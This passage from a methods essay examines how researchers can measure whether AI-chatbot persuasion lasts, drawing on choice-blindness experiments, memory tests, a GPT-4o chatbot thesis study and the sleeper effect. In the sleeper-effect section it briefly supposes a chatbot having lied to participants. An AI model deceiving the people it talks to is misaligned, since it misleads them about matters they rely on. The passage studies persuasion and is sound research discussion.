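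In one experiment, 87 per cent of Democrats said that a disputed accusation had made them less likely to vote for a candidate named Cornish. Yet the difference between Democrats who had seen the accusation and those who hadn't was 0.02 of a scale point, with an interval from −0.61 to 0.65. This estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect, but if the accusation had put off nearly nine Democrats in ten, it should have produced a clearer difference. Many seem to have used the question to say that they disliked the candidate. When the survey let people say how likely they were to vote for Cornish before asking whether the accusation had changed that, the share answering "less likely" fell to 63 per cent.

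Graham and Coppock propose asking people for their current attitude and then for what it would have been if they had never received the information. According to the later *Errata* to their article, questions about change produced an effect with the opposite sign from the experimental estimate in 12 of 20 comparisons, about as often as expected by chance. The counterfactual questions did so in three. Some experimental estimates were close to zero, so a mismatch in sign doesn't always reflect a problem with the question, but both formats were compared with the same experimental results.

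The counterfactual question would be worth adding to a survey that has no baseline, but it cannot replace the baseline in a panel. Months after the chat, Ruth would have to imagine what she would think without a conversation she may barely remember, and she would probably start from her current opinion. If she can no longer tell that her opinion was once at 40, she is unlikely to work that out from a hypothetical question.

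### False feedback about earlier answers

If people infer their past opinions from their present ones, a false record of a past opinion might also change the present one. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested this at Lund University in Sweden. Participants rated 12 political statements on a tablet, such as whether the state should take over running elementary schools. They then went over four of their answers with an experimenter. The software had secretly moved two of these across the midpoint, so that someone who had agreed with a statement now appeared to have disagreed. Some participants only read out each answer, while others also explained it.

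This method is called choice blindness because people often fail to notice that the choice they are shown isn't the one they made. Across two experiments with 372 people, participants corrected about half of the altered answers and accepted the rest as their own. They rated the statements again on paper a few minutes later and once more after about a week.

The fairest estimate counts every altered answer, including the ones people corrected, because the software chose at random which answers to alter. In the first experiment, altered answers had moved 12.8 points towards the false position after a few minutes and 4.6 points after a week, compared with unaltered answers. In the second experiment, the figures were 12.1 and 7.3 points. So between a third and three fifths of the effect lasted a week, although nobody had given the participants any argument for the other side.

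The shift was larger for altered answers that people accepted. After a week, 41 per cent of these in the first experiment and 47 per cent in the second were on the opposite side from the original answer, compared with 12 and 17 per cent of unaltered answers. But people were less likely to accept a change to an opinion they held confidently, so the accepted answers came disproportionately from weaker opinions.

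The same difficulty affects the claim that explaining an answer strengthened the change. Among accepted answers, explaining added about 10 points (interval 3.4 to 16.1). But participants who had to explain also corrected more of the altered answers, 53 per cent compared with 44 in the first experiment and 56 compared with 46 in the second. Having to give reasons may have helped people with firmer opinions notice the alterations, so that those who accepted them were the more persuadable ones. When Strandberg and colleagues counted all the altered answers, explaining added about three points in each experiment, and neither increase was significant.

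Results elsewhere have varied. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered participants' replies during a Swedish election campaign, and the participants detected no more than 22 per cent of the changes. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, used the method in Argentina and, unlike the Swedish researchers, found no change in voting intentions. Their participants were less confident in altered replies than in genuine ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. The US study *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback made people see themselves, "at least momentarily", as more open to competing candidates.

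Researchers running a persuasion panel should therefore not show participants their earlier answers before asking for new ones. Surveys about jobs and income sometimes do this to prevent careless inconsistencies, since people can confirm facts such as who employed them last March. But seeing an earlier opinion may influence the new answer. In the invented example of the traffic charge, the treated group went from 53 right after the conversation to 49 three months later, while the control group went from 41 to 45, leaving an effect of four points. Suppose that showing people their last answer pulls the new one a quarter of the way back towards it. The groups then average 50 and 44, and the effect appears to be six points. If everyone saw their baseline of 40 instead, the same pull would make the effect appear to be three points.

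Strandberg and colleagues' results don't show that true feedback affects later ratings this much, because they didn't compare genuine answers that participants reviewed with answers they never saw again. A panel could test this by showing a random half of each group their previous ratings. Researchers can discuss participants' earlier answers with them after collecting their final ratings.

### Remembering the arguments

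People may keep an opinion after forgetting the reasons for it. The political scientists Lodge, Steenbergen and Brau argued in 1995 that voters keep a running tally of what they think of a candidate, adjusting it when they hear something new and then forgetting the details. Ruth might favour the charge a little more after each argument about bus times and asthma, and later remember only that it seemed a good idea.

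To measure how much people remember, researchers can ask them to write down the arguments or to pick them out from a list. A list needs false items, because someone who says yes to everything would otherwise seem to remember perfectly. Wolfe and Williams mixed sentences from the article their students had read with sentences from the one they hadn't, and calculated

d′ = z(share of true items recognised) − z(share of false items "recognised"),

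where z converts a share into its position on a standard bell curve. If Ruth recognises 70 per cent of the chatbot's arguments but also claims to recognise 30 per cent of arguments it never used, d′ is 0.52 + 0.52, or 1.05. Guessing gives zero. Control participants should take the same test, since a resident who reads the local paper may recognise the arguments without having met the chatbot.

In the spanking experiments, students who remembered the article better did not change their beliefs significantly more. Among those who read an opposing article, scores on the recognition test correlated with belief change at .21 in the first experiment and .03 in the second. With about 60 students in each of these groups, a moderate relationship is still possible. The students took the test shortly after reading, so it couldn't show whether forgetting the arguments over several months would weaken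 the new belief.

### Study 2 of the Waterloo thesis

Sheen's second study examined what people remembered a week after talking with an AI. It began with 867 Americans, of whom 678 returned. Treated participants discussed either kidney markets or free trade with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The chatbot explained to a random part of this group why supporters of their own party favoured the policy, and to the rest why supporters of the other party opposed it. Control participants wrote a paragraph about their own view.

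At the second wave, people first rated the policy again. They then described how vivid their memory of the interaction was, recalled their ratings from before and after it, and wrote down a specific argument they encountered. A coder judged how well each of these answers matched the original conversation. The thesis gives no results for the recalled ratings, which would have shown whether people whose opinions changed also misremembered their original ratings.

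Among the 454 treated people, change from baseline correlated at .12 with the vividness of their memory of the chat (p = .014, approximate interval .03 to .21) and at −.01 with its accuracy (approximate interval −.10 to .08). Vividness and accuracy correlated with each other at only .15, so a person who says she remembers the chat clearly may still get its content wrong.

The vividness result cannot show that remembering a conversation makes its effect last. People who found the subject interesting may have both paid more attention and been more open to changing their minds. Persuasion itself could also make a conversation more memorable. In addition, the measure of change combines how far people's opinions moved on the day with how much of that change lasted. If vivid conversations were more persuasive at the time but their effects faded at the usual rate, the correlation would still be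 positive. Sheen could have addressed this last problem by adjusting for the immediate rating. Checking whether control participants who vividly remembered writing their paragraph had also changed their opinions would have partly addressed the others.

There may also have been little lasting effect to explain. On the day of treatment, the treated group's change exceeded the control group's by 0.36 standard deviations. A week later the difference was 0.13 and no longer significant (p = .10), with an approximate interval of −0.03 to 0.29. Sheen concluded that both kinds of argument were still persuasive after a week, but this conclusion, as in Study 1, mistakenly relied on comparisons with baseline.

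By the same reasoning, the small correlation doesn't show that memory is unimportant. Suppose the lasting effect averages 0.13 standard deviations and varies between people by a similar amount. Even if vividness tracked each person's lasting effect perfectly, it would correlate at only about .13 with measured change, because noise and unrelated events cause nearly all the variation in measured change. A correlation of .12 could therefore occur whether memory matters a great deal or not at all.

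An experiment that manipulated memory would be more informative. A month after the conversation, researchers could ask a random half of the treated group to write down everything they remember about it, and the other half to write about something else. Control participants would get the same two tasks, with the recall task about their neutral chat. If recalling the conversation helps preserve its effect, the treatment effect two months later should be larger in the half that recalled it. Sending people a summary of the arguments would be a poorer test, since it would persuade them again.

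### The sleeper effect

Forgetting can make a message more persuasive. The sleeper effect occurs when people hear an argument along with a reason to distrust it, known as a discounting cue, and are more persuaded later than they were at first. Carl Hovland and colleagues introduced the term in 1949 after studying films shown to US soldiers. The usual explanation is that people still remember the argument after they stop connecting it with its doubtful source. For example, Ruth may remember a leaflet's claim that buses got faster in another city after she has forgotten that the council sponsored the leaflet.

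Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined the available studies and found that persuasion increased over time when both the arguments and the discounting cue had a strong initial impact. The increase was larger when people were more able or motivated to think about the message, and when the cue came after the message. The order may matter because someone who already distrusts a source may never take its arguments seriously enough to remember them.

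Invented treatment effects show what to look for:

| What participants receive | Right after | One month later |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments only | 12 points | 5 points |
| Arguments, then a strong warning about the source | 2 points | 5 points |
| Arguments, then a mild warning | 9 points | 5 points |

Only the strong warning produces a sleeper effect, in which opinion change rises from two points to five. The effect of the mild warning also fades and is gone after a month, but the people who received it are less persuaded than they were at first.

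Debriefing after an AI conversation could act as a discounting cue, and a sleeper effect is more likely when the cue follows the message. Researchers usually collect the immediate rating before the debrief, so they would miss the drop that follows it. If the persuasive effect fell from 12 points to two during the debrief and recovered to five within a month, it would look like ordinary fading from 12 to five. To detect the difference, researchers would need another rating straight after the debrief.

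Telling people about an AI's purpose is probably not a strong enough cue. The warning about persuasive intent in *Just the Facts* had no significant effect, and if people barely discount a message at first, forgetting the cue later will have little effect on their opinions. However, that warning came before the conversation, and revealing afterwards that the chatbot had lied would probably have more effect. In a later wave, researchers could show people a claim the chatbot made and ask whether they had heard it and where. Treated people who accept the claim but attribute it to the news or a friend have lost the information they would need to discount it.

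### Whether forgetting counts against a lasting change

If Ruth remembers nothing of the conversation, that is only weak evidence that it no longer influences her. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often persuaded people remember than others do. Suppose that 40 per cent of the people the chatbot lastingly persuaded can still give one of its arguments, compared with 35 per cent of the others who talked to it. If Ruth cannot give one, the odds that she was lastingly persuaded are multiplied by 60/65, or 0.92. If the odds were even before, the probability falls only from 50 to 48 per cent. The real shares are unknown, but nothing in the Waterloo or spanking studies suggests a large gap between them.

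Forgetting would matter more if researchers wanted to know how well the new opinion will withstand opposing arguments. A resident who can explain why the buses would run faster can answer the next leaflet against the charge, but one who has only a favourable impression may be persuaded by it. At the last wave, researchers could show a random half of each group a short case against the charge and ask for the rating again. If the treatment effect disappears among those who read it, the change had lasted until then but had little to support it.

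Ruth could rate the charge at 53, insist that she always thought so, and sign the petition without remembering that a chatbot had argued for it. Her memory would not show whether the chatbot had lastingly changed an action-guiding belief or she had come round to the charge because of her neighbours.
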